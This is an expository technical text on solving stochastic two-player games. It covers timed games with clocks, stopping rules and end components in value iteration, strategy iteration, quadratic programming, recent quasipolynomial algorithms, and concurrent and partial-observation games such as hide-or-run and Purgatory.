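In many systems, the players also choose how long to wait. *Verification and Control of Turn-Based Probabilistic Real-Time Games* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2019) models this by adding clocks to stochastic games. A move consists of a delay and an action. All clocks run at the same speed, and a transition can reset some of them to zero. Conditions on the clocks determine when each action is available.

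One of their examples has a sender that waits between 1 and 2 time units before sending a message. The medium that carries the message can either hold it for 1 to 2 units and deliver it with probability 0.5, or hold it for 4 units and deliver it for certain. If the message is lost, the sender tries again. Suppose the medium is an opponent and the message must arrive within 4 units. The sender sends as early as it can, at time 1, but the medium chooses the slow delivery, which arrives at time 5, so the value is 0. With a deadline of 5 units, the slow delivery would arrive just in time, so the medium does better to choose the first option and hold the message for 2 units. The message is then lost with probability 0.5, and the medium can delay any second attempt past the deadline, so the value is 0.5.

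Clock readings are real numbers, so such a game has infinitely many states. The digital-clocks method makes the game finite by letting clocks take only whole-number values and stopping the count just above the largest number in any condition. Kwiatkowska and colleagues prove that the finite game has the same value as the original, both for the probability of reaching a target and for the expected cost of reaching it. To include a deadline, the modeller can add a clock that never resets and require it to show at most the permitted time when play reaches the target.

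The proof requires every condition to be closed ("at most 2" rather than "less than 2") and to compare a single clock, not the difference between two clocks, with a whole number. Each state must also limit how long play can stay there, and the probabilities must be rational numbers.

Closed conditions matter because rounding preserves them but can break strict ones. Suppose we round every event time in a run using the same cut-off, down if its fractional part is below the cut-off and up otherwise. Two events at most 2 units apart are still at most 2 apart after rounding, but two events less than 2 apart may become exactly 2 apart, which would break a condition that requires less than 2. Even with closed conditions, digital clocks do not preserve every kind of property. Kwiatkowska and colleagues mention properties that need stopwatches, which can pause, and general nested formulas of temporal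 logic.

Clocks also let a modeller choose which player controls durations. In a case study by Kwiatkowska and colleagues, a scheduler assigns three additions and three multiplications to two processors. In an earlier one-player model, durations had to be fixed, because a scheduler that controlled them would have made every task as short as possible. In the game, the environment chooses the durations and decides when a fault occurs. If each processor can have one fault and a fault always ruins the current task, the best plan uses only the faster processor and takes 18 picoseconds. The environment stretches every task to its limit, 2 picoseconds for an addition and 3 for a multiplication, and causes the fault just before a multiplication finishes, so the processor has to do three additions and four multiplications.

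### Rounded and random durations

Modellers often omit clocks and round each duration to a whole number of steps, which can make a guarantee false. If three moves take 1.4 seconds each, rounding to the nearest second gives a total of 3 seconds instead of 4.2. A 4-second deadline then passes verification even though the system always misses it. Rounding up avoids this error but gives a total of 6 seconds, so a 5-second deadline fails verification even though the system always meets it. Steps of 0.2 seconds represent the durations exactly but require five times as many rounds.

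Rounding up is safe as long as extra time can only hurt the controller, but not when the opponent has a time limit too. In another case study by Kwiatkowska and colleagues, a dishonest recipient in an information-transfer protocol may be able to decode a message before the sender times out. If the modeller rounds the decoding time up past the time-out, the model no longer includes this attack.

Replacing random durations with their averages causes a larger loss. Suppose each move in the small game takes an exponentially distributed time with an average of one second. This distribution is memoryless, so however long a move has already taken, its expected remaining time is still one second. Two moves finish within 3 seconds with probability 0.80, and three moves with probability 0.58. If the agent takes the careful way and then the quick way, and the opponent obstructs, the agent succeeds in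 time with probability 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.58, or about 0.57. When every move takes exactly one second, the same plan guarantees a success probability of 0.8.

An algorithm can solve such a game in continuous time by dividing the time into short intervals and working backwards through them. In each interval, the current move either finishes, with a small probability, or continues. Because the distribution has no memory, the state doesn't need to record how long the move has already taken. The approximation ignores the chance that two moves finish in the same interval. If moves finish at an average rate of at most λ per second and each interval lasts δ seconds, the probability of this is at most (λδ)²/2 per interval. Over *T* seconds, the error in the value is therefore at most λ²*T*δ/2. For the small game with a 3-second deadline and intervals of a millisecond, the bound is 0.0015,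 and the calculation takes 3,000 rounds. Using intervals half as long would halve the bound but double the number of rounds.

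## Solving games that have no deadline

In the small game, five rounds of backward induction are enough to reach 0.85, the value without a deadline. In many other games, no finite number of rounds gives the exact value. Suppose an action leads to success, to failure or back to the same state, each with probability 1/3. The chance of success is 1/3 within one step, 4/9 within two and 13/27 within three. These numbers approach 1/2, the value without a deadline, but never reach it. An algorithm that works this way has to stop at an approximation, and a careless stopping rule can make that approximation badly wrong.

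### Value iteration and slow change

Value iteration repeats the one-step update from backward induction without a fixed deadline, again starting with 1 for target states and 0 for all others. After *i* rounds, each state's number is its value for a deadline of *i* steps. Extra steps cannot hurt the controller, so the numbers never fall. They converge to the state's value with no deadline, and every round gives a lower bound on it.

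The lower bound alone doesn't show how far it is from the true value. Programs often stop when no number changes by more than a small threshold, such as 0.000001. Suppose that at each step a state has a 0.00000005 chance of leading to success, an equal chance of leading to failure, and otherwise stays the same. One of the two must happen eventually, so the value is 0.5. In the first round, however, the number rises only from 0 to 0.00000005, which is below the threshold, so the program stops and reports a probability of almost zero. It would need about 131 million rounds to come within 0.000001 of the true value.

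A relative test, which divides the change by the number, does better but can still fail. *Symbolic Verification and Strategy Synthesis for Turn-based Stochastic Games* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2022) uses one and describes it as simple but common. With a threshold of one in a million, such a test would stop after about 950,000 rounds on this state, with an answer of 0.045.

Stopping early always makes the reported probability too low. If the target is success, the figure is still a true guarantee, though a weak one. The error is more serious if the target is an accident and the analyst wants the highest probability that an opponent can cause it. The reported figure may then be almost zero for an accident that happens half the time.

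A safe rule for when to stop has long existed in theory. The game's value is always a fraction whose denominator has a known limit, so an algorithm can run until only one such fraction is close enough to its estimate, then round to that fraction. *Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (Kelmendi, Krämer and colleagues, 2018) calls this infeasible even for small games, because the number of rounds is always exponential in the number of states.

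### Upper bounds that get stuck

A more practical method also computes an upper bound. This second calculation starts with 0 for states from which play cannot reach the target and 1 for all others, then applies the same update. The value lies between the two bounds, so once they are within 0.000001 of each other, the error is at most 0.000001. This works in the small game, where the upper bounds fall to 0.85 after two rounds and the lower bounds reach 0.85 after five.

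It fails in some games with loops. Suppose the controller can either leave, which succeeds with probability 0.5, or pass to the opponent. The opponent can either leave, in which case the controller succeeds with probability 0.9, or pass back. If either player leaves and the controller does not succeed, the controller fails permanently.

| Round | Lower bound, controller's state | Lower bound, opponent's state | Upper bound, controller's state | Upper bound, opponent's state |
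|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The true value is 0.5 in both states. The opponent can pass back every time, and endless passing counts as failure, so the controller has to leave, which is worth 0.5. But the upper bounds stay at 0.9 forever. Passing seems to be worth 0.9 to the controller because the opponent's state has an upper bound of 0.9, and that bound comes from the upper bound in the controller's state.

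Any number from 0.5 to 0.9, assigned to both states, satisfies the update equations. At 0.7, for example, the controller prefers passing to leaving at 0.5, and the opponent prefers passing back to leaving at 0.9. The equations relate each state's number only to those of its possible successors, so they can hold even if the players pass forever and success never comes. The value is the smallest solution, which is why iteration from below finds it.

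Computer scientists call such a loop an end component. It is a set of states, with some of their actions, in which play can stay forever and move from any state to any other. In the small game, "start" and "exposed" do not form an end component, because every trip around the loop might end the game.

Some end components cause no trouble. If the controller could leave at 0.9 and the opponent at 0.5, both would leave at once, and the equations' only solution would be 0.9 for the controller's state and 0.5 for the opponent's. Kelmendi and colleagues prove that the upper bounds can get stuck only if, in some end component, the opponent's best way out is worth more to the controller than the controller's own best way out.

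### Bounded value iteration

The repair is simple in an MDP, where the controller is the only player. The controller can reach any state of an end component from any other with probability 1, so all states in the component have the same value, and an algorithm can merge them into one state that keeps only the actions that leave the component.

Merging can give wrong answers when there are two players. Suppose the opponent chooses between states A and B, and in each the controller can either return to the opponent's state or leave. Leaving succeeds with probability 0.4 from A and 0.5 from B. The opponent will always choose A, so A and the opponent's state have value 0.4, while B has value 0.5. Merging all three would give them all a value of 0.5. The algorithm should merge only A and the opponent's state, but that requires determining which exit is worth less. In a larger game, the algorithm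 is still computing those exit values, and if they are exactly equal, its estimates may never settle which states to merge.

Kelmendi and colleagues solved this problem with an operation called deflating, which lowers the upper bounds without changing the game. Their method is a form of bounded value iteration, and each round works as follows.

1. Update all lower and upper bounds in the usual way.
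2. Ignore the opponent's actions that look unnecessarily generous to the controller according to the current lower bounds, and find the end components that remain.
3. For each of these components, find the controller's action out of it that has the highest upper bound. Lower the upper bound of every state in the component to that number, unless it is already lower.
4. Stop if the bounds for the initial state are close enough.

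In the loop above, the lower bounds are 0.5 after two rounds, so the method ignores the opponent's exit at 0.9. The two states then form a component that the controller can leave only at 0.5, so their upper bounds fall to 0.5 and the calculation is complete.

If the second step picks the wrong component, deflating can waste time but still gives a valid bound. This is because the opponent can always choose actions that stay inside the component, so the controller must either leave through one of its own exits or remain there forever and fail.

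A proof by contradiction shows that the bounds meet. Suppose some upper bounds stay above the value forever, and consider the states where the gap is largest. If their bounds depended on states with smaller gaps, the next updates would shrink the largest gap. The bounds of these states must therefore depend only on each other, so the states form an end component. But deflating makes their bounds depend on states outside it, which is a contradiction.

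The experiments in the 2018 paper show that finding components takes time. On a model with 62,245 states and one component that needed deflating, the new method took 8 seconds, the same as ordinary value iteration. On another with 34,954 states and 17,477 such components, it took 59 seconds, compared with 6 for ordinary value iteration. A variant that updates only the states reached in simulated runs solved the second model in 4 seconds and explored 570 states.

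Another approach is to guess upper bounds and then check them. If one update raises none of the guessed numbers, they are all upper bounds on the values, because the values are the smallest solution of the equations. *Optimistic and Topological Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (2022) brought this technique to games. An update that lowers none of the guessed numbers does not prove that they are lower bounds. In the loop above, for example, an update leaves 0.7 unchanged in both states although the value is 0.5.

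### Strategy iteration

Strategy iteration, which Hoffman and Karp introduced in 1966, improves whole strategies rather than value estimates. It starts with a memoryless strategy for the controller. Fixing that strategy leaves an MDP for the opponent, which the algorithm solves to find the most damaging reply. It then switches the controller's action wherever another is strictly better under the resulting values, and repeats both steps until no switch helps.

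Suppose the algorithm begins with the quick way in the small game. The value of "start" is then 0.6, and the opponent's best reply in "exposed" is obstruction, which gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. The careful way therefore has value 0.8, so the algorithm switches to it. Against an agent that always takes the careful way, the opponent's best reply is sabotage, and both states have value 0.85. The quick way has value only 0.6, so the algorithm stops with an optimal strategy and the exact value.

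The rule about strict improvement matters because of loops. In the loop with exits at 0.5 and 0.9, leaving and passing are both worth 0.5 to the controller once the values are correct. A controller that breaks the tie in favour of passing will pass forever and never succeed. With a deadline, any action that attains the maximum is optimal, but without one, an analyst with correct values still needs a way to break ties. *Comparison of algorithms for simple stochastic games* (Křetínský, Ramneantu and colleagues, 2022) mentions one solution: choosing at random among all the best-looking actions, so that the controller eventually leaves with probability 1.

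Strategy iteration always finishes, because there are finitely many memoryless strategies and each round produces a better one. The number of rounds can be exponential, but it is usually small in practice. Improving both players' strategies in turn can repeat the same strategies forever.

### Quadratic programming

Solving a game can also be written as an optimisation problem. For MDPs, a linear program is enough, and algorithms solve linear programs in polynomial time. In a game, the two players pull the values in opposite directions, which a linear objective cannot express. Condon used a quadratic one instead. For the small game, with *x* for the value of "start" and *y* for the value of "exposed", the task is to minimise

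(*x* − 0.6)(*x* − *y*) + (*y* − (0.5 + 0.5*x*))(*y* − 0.85)

subject to *x* ≥ 0.6, *x* ≥ *y*, *y* ≤ 0.5 + 0.5*x* and *y* ≤ 0.85.

The constraints ensure that the value of the controller's state is at least that of each of its actions, and the value of the opponent's state is at most that of each of its actions, so neither product can be negative. A product is zero exactly when the state's value equals the value of one of its two actions, so the sum is zero only if both states satisfy the update equations. The only solution here is *x* = *y* = 0.85.

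End components again create extra solutions. To avoid this, Condon added a tiny chance of permanent failure to every move, so that no loop can last forever, and rounded the result afterwards. Křetínský and colleagues point out that this chance must be below (1/4)<sup>*n*</sup> for a game with *n* states. With 27 states, it is already too small for ordinary double-precision arithmetic. Their own version leaves the game unchanged and adds constraints for each end component, but the number of constraints can grow exponentially with the component's size.

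### Model sizes and times

The 2022 comparison tested all three kinds of algorithm on 34 models, the largest with just under 500,000 states. Each run had a limit of 15 minutes, and bounded value iteration had to reach a precision of 0.000001. The table gives some of the times for value iteration. The last three models are artificial, and the researchers included them to test difficult structures.

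| Model | States | End components | Ordinary value iteration | Bounded value iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mdsm1 | 62,245 | 0 | 4 s | 5 s |
| two_inv | 172,240 | 0 | 13 s | 14 s |
| hw10_1, a robot on a 10 × 10 grid | 400,000 | 0 | 10 s | 10 s |
| AV10_2, a robot on a 10 × 10 grid | 106,524 | 6 | 70 s | 81 s |
| AV15_2, a robot on a 15 × 15 grid | 480,464 | 6 | 729 s | not finished |
| MulMec_e3, many small loops | 3,002 | 1,000 | 4 s | 36 s |
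| BigMec_e4, one large loop | 20,003 | 1 | 161 s | 856 s |
| hm_30, a hard case for value iteration | 61 | 0 | under 1 s | not finished |

The guarantee added almost no running time on most of the realistic models. Ordinary value iteration was faster, but its answers were off by more than 0.1 on three of the 34 models, so the time saved is not always worthwhile. A model's size is a poor guide to its difficulty, since bounded value iteration solved one with 400,000 states in 10 seconds but could not finish one with 61 states.

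Implementation details also affect running time. Deflating only once every 100 rounds cut the time for the large loop from 856 to 226 seconds, but raised it for the many small loops from 36 to 151 seconds. The simulation-based variant lost the advantage it had shown in 2018. On the model with 34,954 states, a new implementation of bounded value iteration took 2 seconds.

Quadratic programming did worst. Condon's original version produced a result for only 3 of the 34 models. The improved version solved 19 with one commercial solver and 7 with another. A further variant, which allows products of more than two factors so that states can have more than two actions, solved 26. Strategy iteration performs about as well as value iteration on games, according to *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Stochastic Games with Quantitative Objectives* (Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Weininger, 2023).

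### Expected rewards and long-run averages

To compute expected rewards without a deadline, value iteration starts from 0 and repeats the reward update. In the small game, if the agent always takes the careful way, the longest expected busy time the opponent can force is 3 with four steps left and 3.5 with six, and it converges to 4 as the number of steps grows. Some expected rewards grow without limit, so a program first has to analyse the graph to find the states with infinite value.

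Loops can also make iteration give the wrong answer here. Suppose a controller must minimise its total penalty. It can wait with no penalty or finish with a penalty of 10, and never finishing counts as an infinite penalty. The smallest achievable penalty, *w*, satisfies *w* = min(*w*, 10). Iteration from 0 stays at 0, although the true answer is 10.

The 2023 paper gave the first stopping rules with guaranteed precision for total rewards and long-run averages in stochastic games. Long-run averages are harder than reaching a target because staying in a loop forever can have value. One of the paper's two methods avoids analysing loops in the game. After each round, it uses the current value estimates to choose a strategy for each player. Fixing the opponent's strategy and letting the controller reply as well as possible gives an upper bound, because the opponent's best strategy would be at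 least as bad for the controller. Likewise, fixing the controller's strategy gives a lower bound. A poor choice of strategy only makes the bounds looser. In the loop with exits at 0.5 and 0.9, for example, an opponent that always leaves gives an upper bound of 0.9, and one that always passes back gives 0.5. The same method lets strategy iteration stop early with a known error.

### From exponential to quasipolynomial time

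The running times above are for particular models, while complexity theory studies how the time must grow in the worst case. Condon showed in 1992 that the problem is in both NP and coNP, because memoryless optimal strategies exist. In the small game, the strategy "always careful" is a proof that the controller can succeed with probability at least 0.85, and anyone can check it in polynomial time by solving the MDP that remains once that strategy is fixed. The opponent's strategy "always sabotage" is a proof that the controller cannot achieve 0.9. If the problem were also NP-complete, NP and coNP would be equal, which few theorists believe.

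Short proofs can still be hard to find. If one player has two actions in each of a game's *n* states, that player has 2<sup>*n*</sup> memoryless strategies. In 1995, Ludwig published a randomised algorithm that solves such games in expected time e<sup>O(√*n*)</sup>, which is called subexponential because it grows more slowly than *c*<sup>*n*</sup> for any fixed *c* above 1. With 100 states, there are about 10<sup>30</sup> strategies, but a version of the algorithm needs at most e<sup>20</sup> (about 500 million) improvement steps on average.

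*Improved subexponential analysis of the Random-Action-Removal algorithm* (Zwick, 2026) describes this approach and proves a better bound for games with more than two actions per state. The algorithm removes a random action that its current strategy does not use and solves the smaller game recursively. If the removed action would not improve the resulting strategy, that strategy is also optimal for the whole game. Otherwise, the algorithm switches to that action and starts again from the improved strategy.

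In October 2026, two groups independently lowered the bound to quasipolynomial time, where the exponent is a power of log *n* instead of a power of *n*. *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* (Soleymani and Farina, 2026) solves a more general problem, and the result for games follows from it. At the same time, OpenAI released proofs that an unreleased internal model had produced, which the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists under quasipolynomial algorithms for mean-payoff, stochastic and parity games. The preprint closest to the games in this section is *Turn-based stochastic mean-payoff games in deterministic quasipolynomial time*. Three others cover related games: *Deterministic quasipolynomial-time mean-payoff games*, *Randomized quasipolynomial-time mean-payoff games* and *Mean-payoff parity games in quasipolynomial time*.

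### A shrinking box

Soleymani and Farina's algorithm looks for a fixed point, a list of numbers that an update leaves unchanged. It first adds a small probability γ that the game ends in failure at every step, as in Condon's transformation. Each update then multiplies the largest difference between any two lists of guesses by at most 1 − γ. This makes the update a contraction, so it has exactly one fixed point.

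This removes the false solutions, but value iteration can still take a very long time to get past them. In the loop with exits at 0.5 and 0.9, the upper bounds now fall by a fraction γ in each round. If γ is one in a billion, they take almost 600 million rounds to fall from 0.9 to about 0.5. In general γ has to be exponentially small, so value iteration takes exponentially many rounds.

The new algorithm keeps the fixed point inside a box with one dimension for each state. At first, every side runs from 0 to 1. In each round the algorithm cuts one eighth off every side, from the bottom or the top. After 104 rounds the sides are shorter than 0.000001, however small γ is.

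The difficulty is choosing which end to cut. For each state, the algorithm computes a label, which must be "lo" if the fixed point lies in the lowest eighth of that side and "hi" if it lies in the highest eighth. Anywhere in between, both cuts are safe and the label does not matter. In the small game, the fixed point is close to 0.85 for both states, so either label works in the first round. If the algorithm cuts from the top, the side then runs from 0 to 0.875 and 0.85 is in its highest eighth, so the next label must be "hi".

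To find labels, the algorithm divides the dimensions into those where the box is narrower than the median and those where it is wider. It solves a smaller fixed-point problem for each group, holding all other coordinates at the centre of the box, and combines the two answers into one point. It then applies the update once to that point. If the point hardly moves, it is close enough to the fixed point and the search ends. If not, the updated point shows which sides of the box are nearest to the fixed point and which are farthest. But these labels are reliable only in an extremely thin layer whose thickness depends on γ.

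Boosting, a technique from machine learning, extends the thin labels. It combines many weak predictions into a strong one by a vote, giving more weight to cases that earlier predictions may have got wrong. The algorithm shifts the sides of the box slightly, requests new thin labels and counts the votes. Thickening the layer by a fixed amount each time would take exponentially many requests. With boosting, the number of requests is only a power of log(1/γ), with an exponent proportional to log *d*, where *d* is the number of dimensions.

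Each recursive call halves the number of dimensions, so the recursion is about log *d* levels deep. To come within ε of the fixed point, the algorithm needs at most

(log(1/(γε)))<sup>*C* log² *d*</sup>

operations, where *C* is a constant. For simple stochastic games, log(1/(γε)) is polynomial in the size of the input, so the total is quasipolynomial. The result is accurate enough to round to the exact value. The same algorithm approximates the values of Shapley's games with simultaneous moves.

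As of December 2026, nobody has found an algorithm that solves these games in polynomial time in general. *A Common Exponential Lower Bound for Dantzig and Modified Simplex in Deterministic Discounted Games* (November 2026) shows that two natural rules for choosing which action to switch can take exponential time, even in games without chance. Asadi, Chatterjee and Luo (2026), in *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games*, tried to explain why strategy iteration is so fast in practice. They proved that, in games without chance, variants of it take polynomial time on average if the rewards are changed by small random amounts. An earlier lower bound for MDPs rules out extending this explanation to strategy iteration in stochastic games. Polynomial time is possible in one special case, when the chance of the game ending at each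 step is fixed, at one in 100 for example, and does not shrink as the game grows.

### Consequences for software

The new algorithms are unlikely to replace value iteration or strategy iteration soon. Quasipolynomial bounds are better for very large games but can be worse for small ones. For 100 states, *n*<sup>log₂ *n*</sup> is about 10<sup>13</sup> steps, while the subexponential bound e<sup>2√*n*</sup> is about 500 million. For a million states, the first is about 10<sup>120</sup> and the second is more than 10<sup>860</sup>, so neither calculation is feasible. The constants in Soleymani and Farina's proof are also large. For a game with only two undecided states, such as the small game, their bound on a single boosting call is above 10<sup>23</sup> rounds, while strategy iteration solves the small game in two.

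For anyone using a solver today, the stopping rule matters more than the complexity class. When a solver stops because its values have almost stopped changing, the error in its result is unknown unless it has also computed both a lower and an upper bound.

An analyst can certify a strategy even if the solver that produced it is unreliable. The analyst fixes the strategy and solves the resulting MDP, in which the opponent is the only player, using a method with guaranteed bounds. The strategy's probability of success in the game is at least the lower bound. In the loop with exits at 0.5 and 0.9, this check would show that a controller that passes forever has a guaranteed probability of success of 0.

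## Simultaneous moves and hidden information

In all the games solved so far, the players take turns and both see everything that has happened. Real opponents often act at the same moment as the agent, or see things it cannot. A game's value can change completely depending on what each player sees, even when the moves and their effects stay the same.

### Choosing and blocking a channel

Suppose the controller sends a message on one of two channels and the opponent blocks one of them. The message arrives if it is on the unblocked channel.

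| What the players see | Value |
|---|---|
| The opponent sees the controller's choice before blocking | 0 |
| The controller sees the opponent's block before sending | 1 |
| Both choose at once | 0.5 |

When both choose at once, the controller has to randomise. A controller that always sends on channel 1 guarantees nothing, because under the definition of value the opponent can know the strategy and block channel 1. If the controller chooses by tossing a fair coin, the opponent may know this but not how the coin will land, so the message arrives with probability 0.5 whichever channel the opponent blocks. The controller cannot guarantee more, because an opponent that also tosses a fair coin blocks each message with probability 0.5. With deterministic strategies alone, the lower value would be 0 and the upper value 1, so the game would not be determined.

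In *Automated Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues found the same effect in larger models. A jammer that sees which radio channel a user has picked can jam it. An attacker that knows which detection library a defender is running can choose an attack the library misses. They also modelled two investors whose profits fall if they cash in during the same month. Over three months, the first investor can guarantee an expected profit of 3.75 if the investors decide in turn, and about 4.33 if they decide simultaneously. In the simultaneous version, the first investor invests in the first month with probability 0.49 and otherwise usually in the second month, so the second investor cannot be sure of investing in the same month.

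Hiding a choice does not always help. In a version with one investor and a market that could bar it from investing, the investor gained nothing from simultaneous decisions, because the market could work out when investing was best without seeing the investor's decision.

### A matrix at each state

A matrix game is a single simultaneous choice. Each row is an action of the controller, each column an action of the opponent, and the entry *z*<sub>*ij*</sub> is the controller's result if it plays row *i* and the opponent plays column *j*. For the two channels, the matrix is

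| | block 1 | block 2 |
|---|---|---|
| send on 1 | 0 | 1 |
| send on 2 | 1 | 0 |

The controller needs a probability *p*<sub>*i*</sub> for each row that makes its worst column as good as possible. This is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly: maximise *v* subject to

Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *p*<sub>*i*</sub> *z*<sub>*ij*</sub> ≥ *v* for every column *j*, with every *p*<sub>*i*</sub> ≥ 0 and Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *p*<sub>*i*</sub> = 1.

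Here the constraints are *p*<sub>2</sub> ≥ *v* and *p*<sub>1</sub> ≥ *v*, so the best choice is *p*<sub>1</sub> = *p*<sub>2</sub> = 0.5, which gives *v* = 0.5. A second linear program finds the opponent's best probabilities for the columns. Von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that both programs give the same number, the value of the matrix, val(*Z*). If a single row guarantees that value, the controller does not need to randomise and loses nothing by revealing its choice, as with the single investor.

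Backward induction works as before, except that each state now needs a matrix instead of a maximum or a minimum. With *k* steps left, the value is *v*<sub>*k*</sub>(*s*) = val(*Z*), where

*z*<sub>*ij*</sub> = Σ<sub>*s*′</sub> Δ(*s*, *a*<sub>*i*</sub>, *b*<sub>*j*</sub>)(*s*′) · *v*<sub>*k*−1</sub>(*s*′).

Each entry is the average value of the states that the two actions can lead to. The algorithm solves one linear program per state per round. The resulting probabilities are the optimal strategy for that state and number of steps left.

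### Hide or run

In *Concurrent Reachability Games*, de Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman (2007) adapted a game from earlier work and called it hide-or-run. An agent hiding behind a hill wants to get home, and its opponent has one snowball. In each round the agent hides or runs while the opponent waits or throws.

| | wait | throw |
|---|---|---|
| hide | another round | the agent wins |
| run | the agent wins | the agent loses |

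Let *w* be the value of playing another round. The matrix then has *w* and 1 in the top row, and 1 and 0 in the bottom row. An agent that runs with probability *p* wins with probability (1 − *p*)*w* + *p* if the opponent waits and 1 − *p* if the opponent throws. Running more often raises the first number and lowers the second, so the guarantee is highest where the two are equal:

*p* = (1 − *w*) / (2 − *w*), which gives the value 1 − *p* = 1 / (2 − *w*).

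With no rounds left the value is 0. With one round left it is 1/(2 − 0) = 1/2, with two it is 1/(2 − 1/2) = 2/3, and with three it is 3/4. In general, if the value with *k* − 1 rounds left is (*k* − 1)/*k*, then the value with *k* rounds left is

1 / (2 − (*k* − 1)/*k*) = *k*/(*k* + 1),

and the agent runs in the first of those rounds with probability 1/(*k* + 1). Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Miltersen (2010), in *The complexity of solving reachability games using value and strategy iteration*, give a formula for larger matrices of the same shape, and it yields the same numbers here.

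With three rounds, the agent runs with probability 1/4, then 1/3, then 1/2, so it is equally likely to run in round one, two or three, or not at all. A throw in any given round hits the agent with probability 1/4. An opponent that never throws also wins with probability 1/4, since the agent stays hidden until time runs out with that probability.

The strategy must count the rounds left, but this count need not be secret. *Strategy Complexity of Reachability in Countable Stochastic 2-Player Games* (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2022) classes a step counter as public memory because the opponent can count too. The opponent therefore knows the exact probability that the agent will run in each round, but not whether it will.

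### A value that no strategy attains

Without a deadline, the value of hide-or-run is 1. The deadline values 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on approach 1, which is also the only solution of *v* = 1/(2 − *v*). But Kiefer and colleagues show that no strategy guarantees the agent a win with probability 1. If the agent never runs while the opponent waits, the opponent can wait forever. If the agent might run in some round, the opponent can wait for the earliest such round and throw then.

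The agent can still get home with probability as close to 1 as it likes. If it runs with probability ε in every round, a throw hits it with probability at most ε. If the opponent never throws, the agent eventually runs and gets home. The strategy therefore guarantees getting home with probability at least 1 − ε, but against an opponent that only waits it takes 1/ε rounds on average, which is 100 rounds for a guarantee of 0.99 and 10,000 for 0.9999.

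A program that computes the exact values of this game and then chooses the best action from them would return a strategy with a guarantee of 0. With *w* = 1, the formula gives *p* = 0, so the linear program's solution is to always hide, which never wins against an opponent that waits. Values for a long deadline lead to a much better strategy because they are slightly below 1, so the agent still runs with positive probability.

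Other games have a value of 1 that the controller can attain. Suppose the controller in the channel game can resend a message after each block. If it chooses a channel by flipping a fair coin each time, the message gets through within *k* attempts with probability 1 − 1/2<sup>*k*</sup>, and eventually with probability 1. With ten rounds, the controller succeeds with probability 0.999, while the agent in hide-or-run can guarantee only 10/11, or about 0.91. De Alfaro and colleagues call a win "almost-sure" if some strategy achieves it with probability 1, and "limit-sure" if, for every probability below 1, some strategy achieves it with at least that probability. They proved that an algorithm can find the states that allow each kind of win in quadratic time. The algorithm uses only which transitions are possible or certain, not their exact probabilities.

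### Doubly exponentially small probabilities

Chaining several hide-or-run games makes the delay far longer. Suppose the agent must win *n* of them in a row and goes back to the first whenever it hides while the opponent waits. Running into a snowball still loses the whole chain. Hansen, Koucký and Miltersen call this game Purgatory in *Winning concurrent reachability games requires doubly-exponential patience*.

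With two games in the chain, suppose the agent runs with probability ε in the second. An opponent that always waits there forces it to start again about 1/ε times. If the opponent throws in the first game each time, the agent risks a hit on every attempt. To keep the total risk near ε, the agent must run in the first game with probability only about ε². By the same reasoning, a chain of three requires about ε⁴ in the first game, and the exponent doubles with each game added. Hansen, Koucký and Miltersen prove that any strategy that wins with probability 1 − ε, for ε below 1/2, must use some non-zero probability no larger than

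(ε² / (1 − ε))<sup>2<sup>*n*−2</sup></sup>.

For seven games and a guarantee of 3/4, this is (1/12)<sup>32</sup>, which is less than 10<sup>−33</sup>. The opponent can make such a contest last more than 10<sup>27</sup> rounds on average, which would take over 200 billion years at a billion rounds a second. Watching the opponent and adapting does not help the agent much. An agent that tosses a fair coin every time wins within seven rounds with probability at least 1/128.

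The value without a deadline is therefore a poor guide to what an agent can achieve in practice. Hansen and colleagues ran strategy iteration on the seven-game chain, whose value is 1, and after 100 million iterations the computed guarantee was 0.248. They also show that the value with a deadline of 100 million rounds is no higher than this, so no strategy can guarantee more than about one chance in four within that time.

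Such small probabilities also make it hard to write a strategy down. The number of decimal digits in the smallest probability grows exponentially with *n*, the number of games in the chain. In 2004, three researchers claimed that approximating values was in NP ∩ coNP, because a computer could guess a good strategy and check it quickly. Others found an error in the proof, and in Purgatory every good strategy is too long for this approach when written out in the ordinary way. Later work stored each probability in floating-point form, with a separate exponent. This made the strategies short enough, but checking them seemed to require an oracle, a hypothetical device that answers any NP question in one step.

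Asadi and Chatterjee have since removed the need for the oracle. They place the approximation of values in TFNP, the class of search problems whose solutions always exist and can be checked in polynomial time. They also place the gap problem in NP ∩ coNP. This is the problem of deciding whether the value is at least α + ε or at most α − ε, given that one of the two is true. Both results hold for reaching a target and for long-run averages. Comparing the value exactly with a threshold is harder, since the value can be irrational. They reduce both that question and its negation to whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. None of these results gives a polynomial-time algorithm, and approximating the values is at least as hard as solving turn-based games.

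### Hidden states

A simultaneous move hides one choice for one step, but some games hide part of the state for much longer. In those games, the modeller specifies which situations look the same to each player, and a player's strategy must respond the same way to histories that the player cannot tell apart.

Hidden information makes memory useful. Suppose one of two channels has failed, each is equally likely to be the failed one, and the agent cannot see which it is. If the agent always tries the same channel, it succeeds with probability 0.5. If it flips a fair coin before each attempt and remembers nothing, it succeeds within two attempts with probability 0.75. If it remembers its first attempt and then switches, it is certain to succeed within two attempts. An agent that could see which channel had failed would not need memory, because it could choose the working channel immediately.

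Chatterjee and Doyen (2011) found in *Partial-Observation Stochastic Games* that a controller with partial observation may need exponentially many memory states to win with probability 1 against an opponent that sees everything. They also found that when the controller sees everything and the opponent does not, a controller that cannot randomise may need a number of memory states given by a tower of exponentials (2 to the power 2 to the power 2, and so on). If it can randomise, it needs no memory. More information lets the controller win from more states, but the strategies for doing so can be much harder to carry out.

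Some questions about these games are undecidable: no algorithm can answer them correctly in every case. Chatterjee and Doyen cite the question of whether a single player with partial observation can reach a target with probability at least 1/2 when there is no deadline. An algorithm can try a deadline of one step, then two, then three, and it will eventually find a strategy that exceeds the threshold if one exists. If none exists, the search never ends, and there is no general rule for when to stop it.

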